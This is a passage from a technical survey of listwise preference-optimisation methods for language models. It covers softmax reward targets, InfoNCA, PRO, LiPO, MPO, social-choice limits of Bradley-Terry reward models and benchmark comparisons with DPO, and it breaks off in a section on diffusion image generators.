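Bradley-Terry describes choices between two answers. We can extend it to a group by assuming that the odds between any two answers stay the same whatever other answers are on offer. R. Duncan Luce proposed this condition in 1959, and it is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If judges who see only $y_1$ and $y_2$ pick $y_1$ with odds of $e$ to 1, the odds between those two are still $e$ to 1 when the judges see all four. The probabilities within the group are then proportional to $e^{s_i}$, and since they add up to 1, they are the softmax at $\tau=1$. This is the only rule that satisfies IIA and agrees with Bradley-Terry on every pair.

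A model of noisy judges leads to the same formula, as Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, explain. Each judge adds a random amount to each answer's score and picks the highest total. Let $a_i = s_i/\tau$, and let the random amounts be independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below $t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$. The probability that completion $i$ has the highest total is

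$$\int e^{-(t-a_i)}\prod_{j=1}^{G}\exp\!\big(-e^{-(t-a_j)}\big)\,dt = e^{a_i}\int e^{-t}\exp\!\Big(-e^{-t}\sum_j e^{a_j}\Big)dt = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}.$$

Measured in score points, the noise has a standard deviation of about $1.28\tau$, so a higher reward temperature corresponds to less consistent judges.

### A hidden completion from the optimal policy

Chen and colleagues derive the same distribution in their InfoNCA paper without assuming anything about how judges choose. Suppose someone samples one completion from the optimal policy $\pi^*$ and the other $G-1$ from the reference policy, then shuffles them. Let $\nu$ be the position of the one from $\pi^*$. The probability of seeing this group, if $\nu=i$, is

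$$\pi^*(y_i\mid x)\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x) = \frac{\pi^*(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}\prod_{j=1}^{G}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x).$$

The product on the right is the same for every $i$, and shuffling makes every position equally likely in advance. Bayes' rule therefore leaves only the ratios:

$$P(\nu=i\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_G) = \frac{\pi^*(y_i\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}{\sum_j \pi^*(y_j\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x)} = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}} = q_i.$$

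The second step uses the formula for $\pi^*$, where $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty, and $Z(x)$ cancels. In the example with $\tau=1$, each completion has a 25% chance of being the one from $\pi^*$ before the scores are known. Once they are known, $y_1$ has a 64% chance and $y_4$ has a 3% chance.

The trained policy may have a different penalty strength, because the implicit reward contains its own factor $\beta$. If training makes $p$ equal to $q$ in every group, the policy becomes proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{s/(\beta\tau)}$, so its penalty strength is $\beta\tau$. With $\beta=0.1$, a one-point lead in score multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$ at $\tau=1$ and by $e^{5}$ at $\tau=2$.

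In practice, completions can't be sampled from $\pi^*$, because that policy isn't available yet. Chen and colleagues show that groups sampled entirely from the reference policy give the same training objective if completion $i$ is weighted by $e^{s_i/\tau}/Z(x)$. They then estimate $Z(x)$ by averaging $e^{s/\tau}$ over the group, which makes the weights proportional to $q$. An average over four completions is a rough estimate, but the error only affects how much each group counts in training, so the best $p$ for any single group is still $q$. This argument applies to completions sampled from the reference policy, so other samplers require a correction.

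### Choosing the reward temperature

For a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, $\tau=1$ is the natural starting point, because $q$ then reproduces the reward model's estimated odds that one answer is preferred to another. Ratings out of ten don't correspond to odds in this way, so developers have to tune $\tau$.

Kim, Seo and colleagues did this for pairs of responses in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024). They replaced DPO's fixed label with the target probability $\sigma(\gamma m)$, where $m$ is the difference between the two ratings and $\gamma = 1/\tau$, and chose $\gamma$ by accuracy on held-out data. In their example, answers rated 10 and 1 get target probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and answers rated 10 and 7 get 0.7 and 0.3, which corresponds to a $\tau$ of a little over 3.

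Their experiments test score gaps more directly than the InfoNCA results do, because both methods learn from pairs and the main difference is the label. The table gives MT-Bench scores for Gemma models trained on UltraFeedback and on SHP, a set of Reddit answers in which the users' votes serve as scores:

| Model and data | Before | DPO | Soft target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
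| 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| 2B, SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| 7B, SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

The gains on UltraFeedback are small relative to the benchmark's noise. On SHP they are large, and ordinary DPO made the 7-billion-parameter model worse. Kim and colleagues suggest that human preferences are noisier, which would make it more harmful to treat a narrow lead in votes as a certain win.

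Chen and colleagues instead used a very low default temperature, $\tau=0.01$, on UltraFeedback's ten-point ratings. Unless they scaled the ratings down first, a half-point lead multiplies the odds by $e^{50}$, so $q$ gives almost all the probability to the top answer except where ratings tie. InfoNCA's lead over DPO would then have to come from the extra losing answers, and couldn't count as evidence that using the size of score gaps helps. They also tried temperatures up to 3.33 and found that performance depended less on $\tau$ than on $\beta$.

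### Losses that use less of the scores

Several methods use only part of the information in the scores. Number the completions from the highest score to the lowest, and write $\hat r_i$ for the implicit reward of $y_i$. The losses for one group are:

| Labels | Loss | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax target | $-\sum_i q_i\log p_i$ | only the overall level of the scores |
| Winner only | $-\log p_1$ | the order of the losers and all gaps |
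| Full ranking (Plackett-Luce) | $-\sum_{k=1}^{G-1}\log\dfrac{e^{\hat r_k}}{\sum_{j\ge k}e^{\hat r_j}}$ | all gaps |
| Weighted pairs (LiPO-λ) | $\sum_{i<j}\Delta_{ij}\log\big(1+e^{\hat r_j-\hat r_i}\big)$ | some of the gap sizes |
| Good set $S^+$ and bad set (MPO) | $-\log\sum_{i\in S^+}p_i$ | order and gaps within each set |

Like DPO, all of these losses except the softmax one lack finite target gaps.

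The winner-only loss is the limit of the softmax loss as $\tau$ approaches zero. At the start of training, it pushes $y_2$, $y_3$ and $y_4$ down equally, although $y_2$ is one point behind the winner and $y_4$ is three behind.

The Plackett-Luce loss applies the winner-only loss at each stage of the ranking. This teaches the policy that $y_2$ is better than $y_4$, but it treats the ranking as certain. A judge who picked completions with the softmax probabilities at $\tau=1$ would rank the example's completions in this order only 31% of the time ($0.644\times0.665\times0.731$).

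*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), which has this form. Its implicit reward is the average log-probability per token, without a reference policy, and it adds a term that directly raises the probability of the best answer. Song and colleagues recognised that PRO penalises near-ties too heavily. In a variant, they multiply each loser's term by its score gap to the winner of the round, which restores some of the gap information.

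The comparison of PRO and DPO used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, with a second reward model scoring the results. With two answers per prompt, PRO scored 55.4 and DPO 52.8. A ranking of two answers is a pair, so that lead must come from PRO's other features. With a third answer from the weaker model Alpaca, DPO was slightly ahead, 59.3 to 58.7. With a third answer from ChatGPT, PRO led 68.0 to 64.1. These results don't show a consistent benefit from the ranking itself.

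Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, borrowed their losses from research on search engines. LiPO-λ applies the DPO loss to every pair, with the weight

$$\Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\big|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+k_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+k_j)}\right|.$$

Here $\psi_i$ is the average probability that $y_i$ beats a member of the group, and $k_i$ is its current rank by implicit reward. A pair's weight is the change in discounted cumulative gain, a standard search metric, that would result from swapping the two answers' ranks. Once the policy ranks the example correctly, the pair $y_1,y_2$ has about seven times the weight of the pair $y_3,y_4$, although the answers in each pair are one point apart. Giving more weight to the top pair suits a search engine, whose users mostly look at the top results, and a chat model that rarely produces its worst answers.

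Liu and colleagues compared the losses on a 770-million-parameter model with eight completions per prompt. The table shows how often a larger language model preferred the result to the reference answer:

| Loss | Reddit summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with a listwise target | 58.6% | 28.9% |
| DPO on all pairs | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| Plackett-Luce | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3% | 47.9% |

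Human raters who compared summaries from LiPO-λ, DPO and Plackett-Luce chose LiPO-λ's as the best 40% of the time, DPO's 19% and Plackett-Luce's 16%. *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2024) optimises a normalised version of the same metric and also reports better results than pairwise and listwise baselines.

Liu and colleagues describe the first row as a version of Chen and colleagues' method, but its target is $\psi_i/\sum_j\psi_j$, with no exponential or temperature. For the example, this gives 0.38, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.12, which is flatter than $q$ at $\tau=2$. In a group of eight, even an answer certain to beat all the others would get only 0.23. The poor result in the first row therefore shows that a nearly flat target works badly. It doesn't show how a softmax with a well-chosen $\tau$ would have done.

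*Multi-Preference Optimization* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) splits each group at its mean score and raises the total share of the higher-scoring set. The example's mean is 0.5, so the loss raises $p_1+p_2$ but doesn't specify how to divide that total between the two answers. The weighted version adds $\alpha_w\,|s_i-\bar s|$ to each implicit reward inside the loss, where $\bar s$ is the mean score. With $\alpha_w=1$, the loss initially pushes $y_1$ and $y_4$ 2.7 times as strongly as the two middle answers.

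They argue that a softmax target needs accurate score sizes, which reward models often can't supply, whereas their method mainly requires identifying which answers are better than average. The concern about noise is fair, but the mean also depends on score sizes. If the reward model wrongly gave $y_1$ a score of 20, the mean would rise to 5 and $y_2$ would move to the bad set, while rankings and winner-only labels would stay the same.

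### Can one score represent people's preferences?

All of these methods start from a single score per answer, which is a strong assumption when annotators disagree. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey what happens to a Bradley-Terry reward model in that case. With unlimited data and a separate free score for every answer, the model ranks answers by their *Borda score*, the probability that a random annotator prefers the answer to a random alternative. At the minimum of the loss, every answer satisfies

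$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big],$$

and since the right-hand side increases with $r(y)$, the two orders agree.

Consider a contested question with a direct, a balanced and an evasive answer. Suppose 55% of annotators rank them in that order, while 45% put the balanced answer first, the evasive one second and the direct one last. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores are 0, 0.53 and −0.99:

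| Answer | People's first choice | $q$ at $\tau=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 55% | 0.33 |
| Balanced | 45% | 0.55 |
| Evasive | 0% | 0.12 |

The balanced answer gets the largest share although a majority prefers the direct one, and the evasive answer gets 12% although nobody would choose it. If the comparisons left out the evasive answer, the direct answer would score higher than the balanced one. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports such a reversal in a simulation, where adding a third option moved nearly all of the trained policy's probability from one of the original two to the other. The direct answer also comes first if developers label each pair with the majority verdict instead of the individual votes, because it then wins both of its comparisons.

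Whether the Borda result is a mistake depends on what the developer wants. One argument for it is that every annotator ranks the balanced answer first or second, while 45% rank the direct answer last. Critics of Borda object that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

Near-duplicates are a clearer problem. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu and colleagues give the example of guessing a person's favourite pet when half the population prefers dogs and half prefers cats. If the options are "dog", "cat" and "feline", a softmax with equal scores gives each a probability of one third, although "dog" should stay at one half because "feline" only duplicates "cat".

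They also show how this can corrupt a reward model. For one prompt, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, they simulated annotators who preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of tests. Another, trained on choices among one GPT-3.5 answer and three similar GPT-4 answers, did so in less than 50%. The three GPT-4 answers had split the vote, so each looked less popular than the GPT-3.5 answer. Human choices of the best answer in a group are therefore risky training data for a winner-only or Plackett-Luce loss. Training the reward model on pairs and then using it to score groups avoids this failure.

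Pairwise comparisons don't remove the problem entirely, because the Borda score depends on which alternatives annotators see. Halpern and colleagues describe a weighted Bradley-Terry loss that gives less weight to answers in crowded regions of an embedding space. The loss provably limits the effect of near-duplicates, though the result depends on the choice of embedding. Real reward models also can't set each answer's score independently. With a linear reward model on fixed features, the fitted scores can even contradict a unanimous preference.

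These objections don't apply to the hidden-completion argument, because it doesn't depend on any claim about how people choose from a group. It shows that $q$ is the right target for a given reward, but not whose preferences that reward represents.

One reply is to drop the single score and keep the pairwise preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) represents each answer with an embedding, which can represent cycles that no set of scores can. *Nash learning* uses pairwise preferences directly to search for a policy whose answers win at least half of their comparisons against any other policy's. For a single prompt without a KL penalty, the solution is a *maximal lottery*. In a three-way cycle with equal majorities, it gives each answer a probability of one third, as a softmax of equal scores would. In the contested example, it gives all the probability to the direct answer, which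 45% of annotators like least. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that, when each annotator supplies one comparison, maximal lotteries have the best possible worst-case guarantee for average satisfaction, but that doesn't make them fair to minorities.

A different reply fits more easily into the softmax method. Developers can build a separate target for each group of annotators, or for each criterion, and mix them:

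$$q_i = \sum_m w_m\,\frac{e^{s_i^{(m)}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j^{(m)}/\tau}}, \qquad \sum_m w_m = 1.$$

In the contested example, with one set of scores per camp and a small $\tau$, the mixture gives probabilities of 0.55, 0.45 and 0, which match the shares of people's first choices. In the pet example, it gives "dog" a probability of one half and the two words for cat a quarter each. Averaging the scores before taking the softmax would not preserve these proportions.

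*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mixes one target per UltraFeedback criterion, such as helpfulness and honesty. Averaged over six benchmarks, the method beat DPO on all four models tested, by 1.0 to 4.8 points. The benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning, so they don't test whether the policy represents conflicting preferences better. Using the helpfulness ratings alone gave an average of 45.6, apparently on the smallest Llama model, where DPO scored 43.7 and the full method 46.2. If so, most of the gain on that model came from something other than mixing.

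They also propose changing the weights after training to suit different users. During training they draw the weights at random, but the policy in their loss doesn't take the weights as input. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so such a policy learns the average mixture. Serving different users would require putting the weights in the prompt or training separate policies.

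## Fitting the policy's distribution to the reward model's

Once the target $q$ exists, training changes the policy's weights to bring its own winning-response distribution $p$ closer to $q$. With the InfoNCA loss of Chen and colleagues, training repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of prompts, each with its $G$ completions and its target $q$.
2. Run the policy on every completion and add up the log-probabilities of the tokens to get $\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$. Read $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)$ from the stored data.
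3. Compute the implicit rewards $\hat r_i = \beta\,[\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)]$.
4. Take the softmax of the implicit rewards within each group to get $p$.
5. Compute the cross-entropy $\mathcal L = -\sum_i q_i\log p_i$ for each group and average it over the batch.
6. Change $\theta$ slightly in the direction that lowers the average, leaving $q$ and the reference policy as they are.
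7. Go back to step 1 with the next batch.

The table shows steps 2 to 4 at some point during training, for the prompt whose completions scored 2, 1, 0 and −1. The log-probabilities are invented but realistic in size, and $\beta=0.1$.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | $y_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | −120 | −95 | −110 | −102 |
| $\log\pi_\theta$ | −115 | −94 | −112 | −106 |
| Implicit reward $\hat r$ | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
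| $p$ | 0.389 | 0.260 | 0.193 | 0.158 |
| $q$ at $\tau=1$ | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 |

The policy is still $e^{21}$ times as likely to write $y_2$ as $y_1$. But $y_1$ has the larger $p$, because training raised its probability by a factor of $e^5$ and that of $y_2$ only by a factor of $e$.

The softmax cancels $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is the same for all completions of a prompt, so none of the steps involves $Z(x)$. This cancellation requires summing the token log-probabilities over the whole completion. Leng and colleagues and *Listwise Policy Optimization* divide this sum by the number of tokens $|y_i|$, which keeps long answers from dominating. The term then becomes $\beta\log Z(x)/|y_i|$, which differs between completions of different lengths and doesn't cancel. Length-averaged losses can still work well, but the optimality proof below doesn't cover them.

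### The gradient is the difference between the two distributions

Since the $q_i$ add up to 1, the loss for one group is

$$\mathcal L = -\sum_i q_i\,\hat r_i + \log\sum_j e^{\hat r_j}.$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $\hat r_k$ is $-q_k$. The derivative of the second is $e^{\hat r_k}/\sum_j e^{\hat r_j}$, which is $p_k$. The reference policy is constant, so $\nabla_\theta\hat r_k = \beta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)$, and therefore

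$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\hat r_k} = p_k-q_k, \qquad \nabla_\theta\mathcal L = \beta\sum_{k=1}^{G}(p_k-q_k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x).$$

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it pushes each implicit reward by an amount proportional to $q_k-p_k$. A completion with less probability under $p$ than under $q$ goes up, and one with more goes down. In the example:

| Stage | Implicit rewards | Pushes $q_k-p_k$ | $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ |
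|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0, 0 | +0.394, −0.013, −0.163, −0.218 | 0.439 |
| During training | 0.5, 0.1, −0.2, −0.4 | +0.255, −0.024, −0.106, −0.126 | 0.182 |
| Match | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

At the start, $p$ is one quarter for every completion. The second-best completion, $y_2$, has a target of 0.237, so the loss pushes $y_2$ down slightly even though its score is above the group's average. If each implicit reward could move independently, the implicit reward of $y_2$ would fall slightly, then rise as $y_1$'s share of $p$ grew, and finish at 0.5.

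In a real model the implicit rewards can't move independently, because the same weights produce every completion. An update that raises the implicit reward of $y_1$ also tends to raise those of similar completions. This could be how $y_2$ reached 0.1 in the middle row even though its push was negative from the start.

*Listwise Policy Optimization* lists three properties of these coefficients:

- None is larger than 1 in size.
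- They add up to zero.
- They shrink to zero as $p$ approaches $q$.

The bound limits the damage from an outlier in the scores. If the reward model wrongly gave $y_4$ a score of 20, the first push on it would be in the wrong direction, but its size would be +0.75, and a score of 200 would not make it larger.

Because the coefficients add up to zero, the loss constrains only the completions' relative probabilities. All four could become less probable together without raising the loss. Chen and colleagues' second loss, NCA, addresses this problem.

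The log-probability of a completion is a sum over its tokens, so every token in a completion receives the same coefficient. If $y_1$ contains one false sentence, the update reinforces that sentence as much as the rest. The coefficients are plain numbers, so a program can compute them first and then apply them to one completion at a time, as Leng and colleagues do to save memory.

The cross-entropy equals $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ plus the entropy of $q$, which stays constant during training. At a match, the cross-entropy therefore equals the entropy of $q$, not zero as Chen and colleagues write. In the example, it starts at $\log 4=1.386$, has fallen to 1.130 in the middle row, and can't go below 0.948. For a prompt whose completions all have the same score, it can't go below 1.386. Subtracting the entropy of $q$ makes losses comparable between prompts.

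### Does the gradient fade in practice?

In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) uses the same cross-entropy to fit a policy to completions the policy has just sampled, and proves that $p=q$ is the only distribution over the group at which the coefficients are all zero. He trained a small transformer that received a reward only if all eight of its output tokens were correct. With his method, the gradient's size rose sharply while the model was learning and then fell almost to zero. With GRPO, it stayed well above zero even after the error rate had stopped improving, at 12.7%.

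Kaddour attributes the difference to the vanishing coefficients, but the measurement doesn't isolate their effect. It covers the first update after each round of sampling, when the policy is still the one that generated the completions. His gradient can then be zero only if all the scores in a group are equal. Nearly all of his model's completions were correct and so had equal scores, while the GRPO model still had groups containing both right and wrong answers.

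Reusing the same completions for several updates is a better test, because a fixed target should stop the policy from overshooting. Kaddour tried between 1 and 16 passes over each batch, and the final error stayed below 2.3% in every case.

The coefficients can also cancel when $p_k$ and $q_k$ don't match, because the weight update depends only on the sum $\sum_k(p_k-q_k)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)$. Two identical completions have the same gradient vector, so only the sum of their coefficients matters. The same is true to a lesser extent of near-duplicates, whose probabilities a model of limited size may be unable to move apart.

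### A match on every group gives the optimal policy

We match the distributions to reach the policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty. Both goals give the same policy when the penalty has strength $\beta\tau$. Chen and colleagues prove this for $\beta=1$. The general proof takes three steps.

First, the cross-entropy for a group is the entropy of $q$ plus $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$, so it has its minimum where $p=q$ and nowhere else.

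Second, the optimal policy reaches that minimum in every group at once. With penalty strength $\beta\tau$, it is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{s(x,y)/(\beta\tau)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that belongs to this penalty. Its implicit reward is $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = s(x,y)/\tau-\beta\log Z(x)$, and the softmax of these values is $q$.

Third, no other policy does so. Suppose $\pi_\theta$ matches the target in every possible group. Then any two completions $y$ and $y'$ that can appear together satisfy

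$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)} = \frac{s(x,y)-s(x,y')}{\tau}.$$

If we hold $y'$ fixed and let $y$ vary over all completions, the equation implies that $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $s(x,y)/(\beta\tau)$ plus a number that depends only on the prompt. The probabilities of all completions must add up to 1, so this number must be $-\log Z(x)$, and therefore $\pi_\theta=\pi^*$.

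The proof also answers an objection to the target. Gupta and colleagues argue that their own loss teaches a clearer distinction than InfoNCA because it drives the rejected completions' share of $p$ towards zero. InfoNCA leaves the worst completion in the example with 3% of $p$, but $p$ compares how much the completions' probabilities have changed from the reference policy, not how likely the model is to generate them. With $\beta=0.1$, matching the target means that the odds of $y_4$ against $y_1$ have fallen by a factor of $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion.

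The result depends on several conditions, and real training meets them only in part.

The model must have enough capacity to represent $\pi^*$. If it doesn't, minimizing the cross-entropy yields only an approximation, which depends on the groups that appear in training.

**Coverage.** Every completion the reference policy could generate must have some chance of appearing in a group with every other. Otherwise the loss doesn't constrain the missing ones. For example, a policy could satisfy the targets for $y_1$ to $y_4$ exactly while giving most of its probability to a fifth completion that nobody sampled or scored. A fixed dataset with four completions per prompt contains almost none of the possible completions, so training relies on the model generalising from those in the dataset.

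A completion's score must not depend on the other completions in its group, but dividing by the group's standard deviation makes it do so. In a group with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, the division leaves the best two completions 0.89 apart. If the other two scored −4 and −5 instead, the best two would be 0.33 apart. No policy can match both gaps, so it ends up with one in between. Kaddour standardises the scores this way because a spread of 100 points would otherwise put nearly all of the target's probability on one completion.

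Matching the reward model's distribution takes enough training, and InfoNCA's own experiments didn't come close to a match. Chen and colleagues combined their default $\tau=0.01$ with an equally small $\beta$, which makes the penalty strength 0.0001. On unscaled ratings, a half-point lead would require the log-probability gap between two answers to widen by 5,000, or ten per token in a 500-token answer. They made one pass through the data, about 2,000 updates, and each group of completions contributed to only one update. The short training kept their policy near the reference, and the theorem is little help in predicting where it ended up.

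The last condition also affects the choice of $\beta$ and $\tau$. The pairs $\beta=0.1,\ \tau=1$ and $\beta=1,\ \tau=0.1$ have the same optimal policy, but the second makes it harder to reach. At $\tau=0.1$, the target gives $y_1$ a probability of 0.99995. Once $p_1$ passes 0.99, every push is smaller than 0.01, whether or not $y_2$, $y_3$ and $y_4$ are correctly spaced. A larger $\tau$ with a smaller $\beta$ keeps some weight on $y_2$, $y_3$ and $y_4$, so their scores affect training for longer.

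### What the reference policy contributes

Dropping the reference policy would save computation, and some preference losses do so. Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing the implicit reward with $\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ and leaving everything else in the loss as it was:

| Training | MT-Bench | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.45 | 0 |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 0.47 |
| InfoNCA without the reference | 4.65 | 4.39 |
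| Without the reference, plus ordinary fine-tuning loss | 7.15 | 0.26 |

Without the reference, the model became worse than before training, because the loss then pushes two completions with equal scores toward equal probabilities. In the example, $y_2$ was $e^{25}$ times as probable as $y_1$ before training, mostly because of things unrelated to quality, such as length and choice of words. Training on this loss would tend to remove such differences. Adding a term that trains the model to imitate good answers reversed most of the decline.

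Kaddour's version has no fixed reference policy. It computes $p$ as a softmax of raw log-probabilities and puts the comparison with an earlier model in the target, $q_i\propto p_i^{\text{old}}e^{u_i}$, where $p^{\text{old}}$ comes from the policy that sampled the group and $u_i$ is the standardised score. When he removed $p^{\text{old}}$ from the target, the error on ten-token outputs rose from 7.4% to over 99%. His model and task differ from Chen and colleagues', but the conclusion is the same, that the scores should determine how the probabilities change, not the probabilities themselves.

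When the two distributions match, Kaddour's formula gives the same kind of solution as InfoNCA with $\beta=1$ and the old policy as the reference, but the updates before then can differ a lot. For the four completions in the first table, the softmax of the reference log-probabilities gives $y_2$ 99.9% of the weight. The scores change that weight by less than 0.001, so $y_1$ would receive almost no push. Short outputs don't have this problem, and averaging log-probabilities over length reduces it.

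### Two completions and a small temperature give DPO

With two completions, the softmax becomes a logistic function of a difference. For a higher-scored completion $y_w$ and a lower-scored $y_l$,

$$p_w=\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l), \qquad q_w=\sigma\!\left(\frac{s_w-s_l}{\tau}\right), \qquad \mathcal L=-q_w\log p_w-(1-q_w)\log(1-p_w).$$

As $\tau$ approaches 0, only $-\log p_w$ remains, which is the DPO loss. The coefficient on the winner becomes $p_w-1=-\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$, the same weight as in DPO's gradient.

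The limit removes information about how close two scores are. In the sky example, A and B are nearly tied. Their scores differ by 0.5, so at $\tau=1$ the target for A is 0.62.

| Implicit-reward gap, A minus B | Push on A with DPO | Push on A with target 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.12 |
| 0.5 | +0.38 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.12 | −0.26 |

Unlike DPO, the soft target stops pushing at 0.5 and pulls A back if training on other prompts has carried it too far.

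Sun and colleagues place a variant called cDPO between these two. It gives every winner the same target probability $c$, so the target gap is finite but doesn't depend on the scores. With $c=0.9$, the gap is $\log 9\approx 2.2$ for every pair. They also report that NVIDIA had already used the two-completion loss with score-dependent targets to train Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct before they extended these targets to larger groups.

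### Tests against DPO

Some results of InfoNCA's test on UltraFeedback appeared earlier. The full scores, in which three-pair DPO sets the best answer against each of the others, are less one-sided:

| Training of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Human win rate against one-pair DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 7.34 | 90.60 | 50.0 |
| DPO, three pairs | 7.22 | 91.60 | 58.1 |
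| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.29 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.35 | 56.9 |

InfoNCA came first on both automatic benchmarks and second in the human comparison. Chen and colleagues explain that their loss provably leads to the optimal policy while DPO on several pairs has no such guarantee. Since their training stopped so far from that optimum, the guarantee is a weak explanation. The losses' first pushes on the four-score example are more informative:

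| Loss | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | $y_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair (average over random losers) | +0.50 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| DPO, three pairs, summed | +1.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| DPO, all six pairs, summed | +1.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| InfoNCA, $\tau$ near zero | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| InfoNCA, $\tau=1$ | +0.39 | −0.01 | −0.16 | −0.22 |

At the low temperature Chen and colleagues used, InfoNCA starts in exactly the same direction as DPO on three pairs, and on average in the same direction as DPO on one pair. The losses diverge only later, when InfoNCA concentrates on the losing answers that still have the most weight, so it is unsurprising that human raters scored InfoNCA and three-pair DPO about equally. DPO on all six pairs differs because it raises the second-best answer and puts as much emphasis on separating the two worst answers as the two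 best.

The differences are also small relative to the noise. MT-Bench has 80 questions, so with one verdict on each, a win rate near 50% would have a standard error of 5.6 points. The one-pair entry appears to be the released chat model Zephyr, whose training recipe may have differed in other ways. The result shows that the method works on a real language model, but it is weak evidence that the method beats DPO.

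Two later groups tested the same loss, and neither found an advantage. Gupta and colleagues included InfoNCA as a baseline for their set-based loss, again on UltraFeedback:

| Model and benchmark | DPO | DPO, all pairs | InfoNCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 (length-corrected) | 16.6 | 14.9 | 14.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | 12.7 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 (length-corrected) | 16.9 | 16.3 | 15.9 |
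| Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | 18.5 | 13.7 | 14.8 |

None of the four gaps between DPO and InfoNCA reaches two standard errors, but all favour DPO. On MT-Bench, InfoNCA was slightly ahead for Mistral (7.0 to 6.7) and slightly behind for Llama (7.6 to 7.7). Gupta and colleagues had less reason to tune InfoNCA than their own method, which did better than both on AlpacaEval 2, so InfoNCA may be able to do better than it did here.

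Sun and colleagues had no such rivalry, since their framework includes both losses and they recommend the softmax one. They sampled completions from the model they were about to train, scored them with a large reward model, and then used the same reward model to evaluate the trained policies. This arrangement should favour a method that uses score sizes, because the training scores contain no error by the standard of the final test. On held-out chat prompts, the average rewards were:

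| Starting model | Before | DPO, one pair | Softmax target, four completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.284 | 5.503 ± 0.016 | 5.525 ± 0.007 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.469 | 5.805 | 5.788 |

The two methods are about equal at both sizes. For the 8-billion-parameter model, their 95% confidence intervals from three runs overlap. For the larger model, DPO had the higher win rate against the starting model, 81.7% to 77.1%, but that result comes from a single run.

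So far, fitting the whole distribution on stored data performs about as well as DPO. Its demonstrated advantages are that it has a finite target and accepts groups of any size. These experiments don't show that it produces a better model.

### A version for image generators

Diffusion image generators need a different way to compute the implicit reward, because the probability they give to a finished image can't be computed efficiently. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from pictures. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* introduces Diffusion LAIR, which uses a substitute that earlier work developed for DPO. Training adds noise to a candidate image, and both the current model and the reference model predict that noise. The implicit reward $\hat r_i$ is the reference model's squared error minus the current model's, up to a constant factor. It is positive if the current model reconstructs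 that image better than the reference model does.

The method turns the scores of a prompt's $G$ images into the usual softmax $q$, subtracts the uniform distribution to get weights $w_i=q_i-1/G$, and minimises

$$-\sum_i w_i\,\hat r_i+\frac{\lambda}{G}\sum_i\hat r_i^{\,2}.$$

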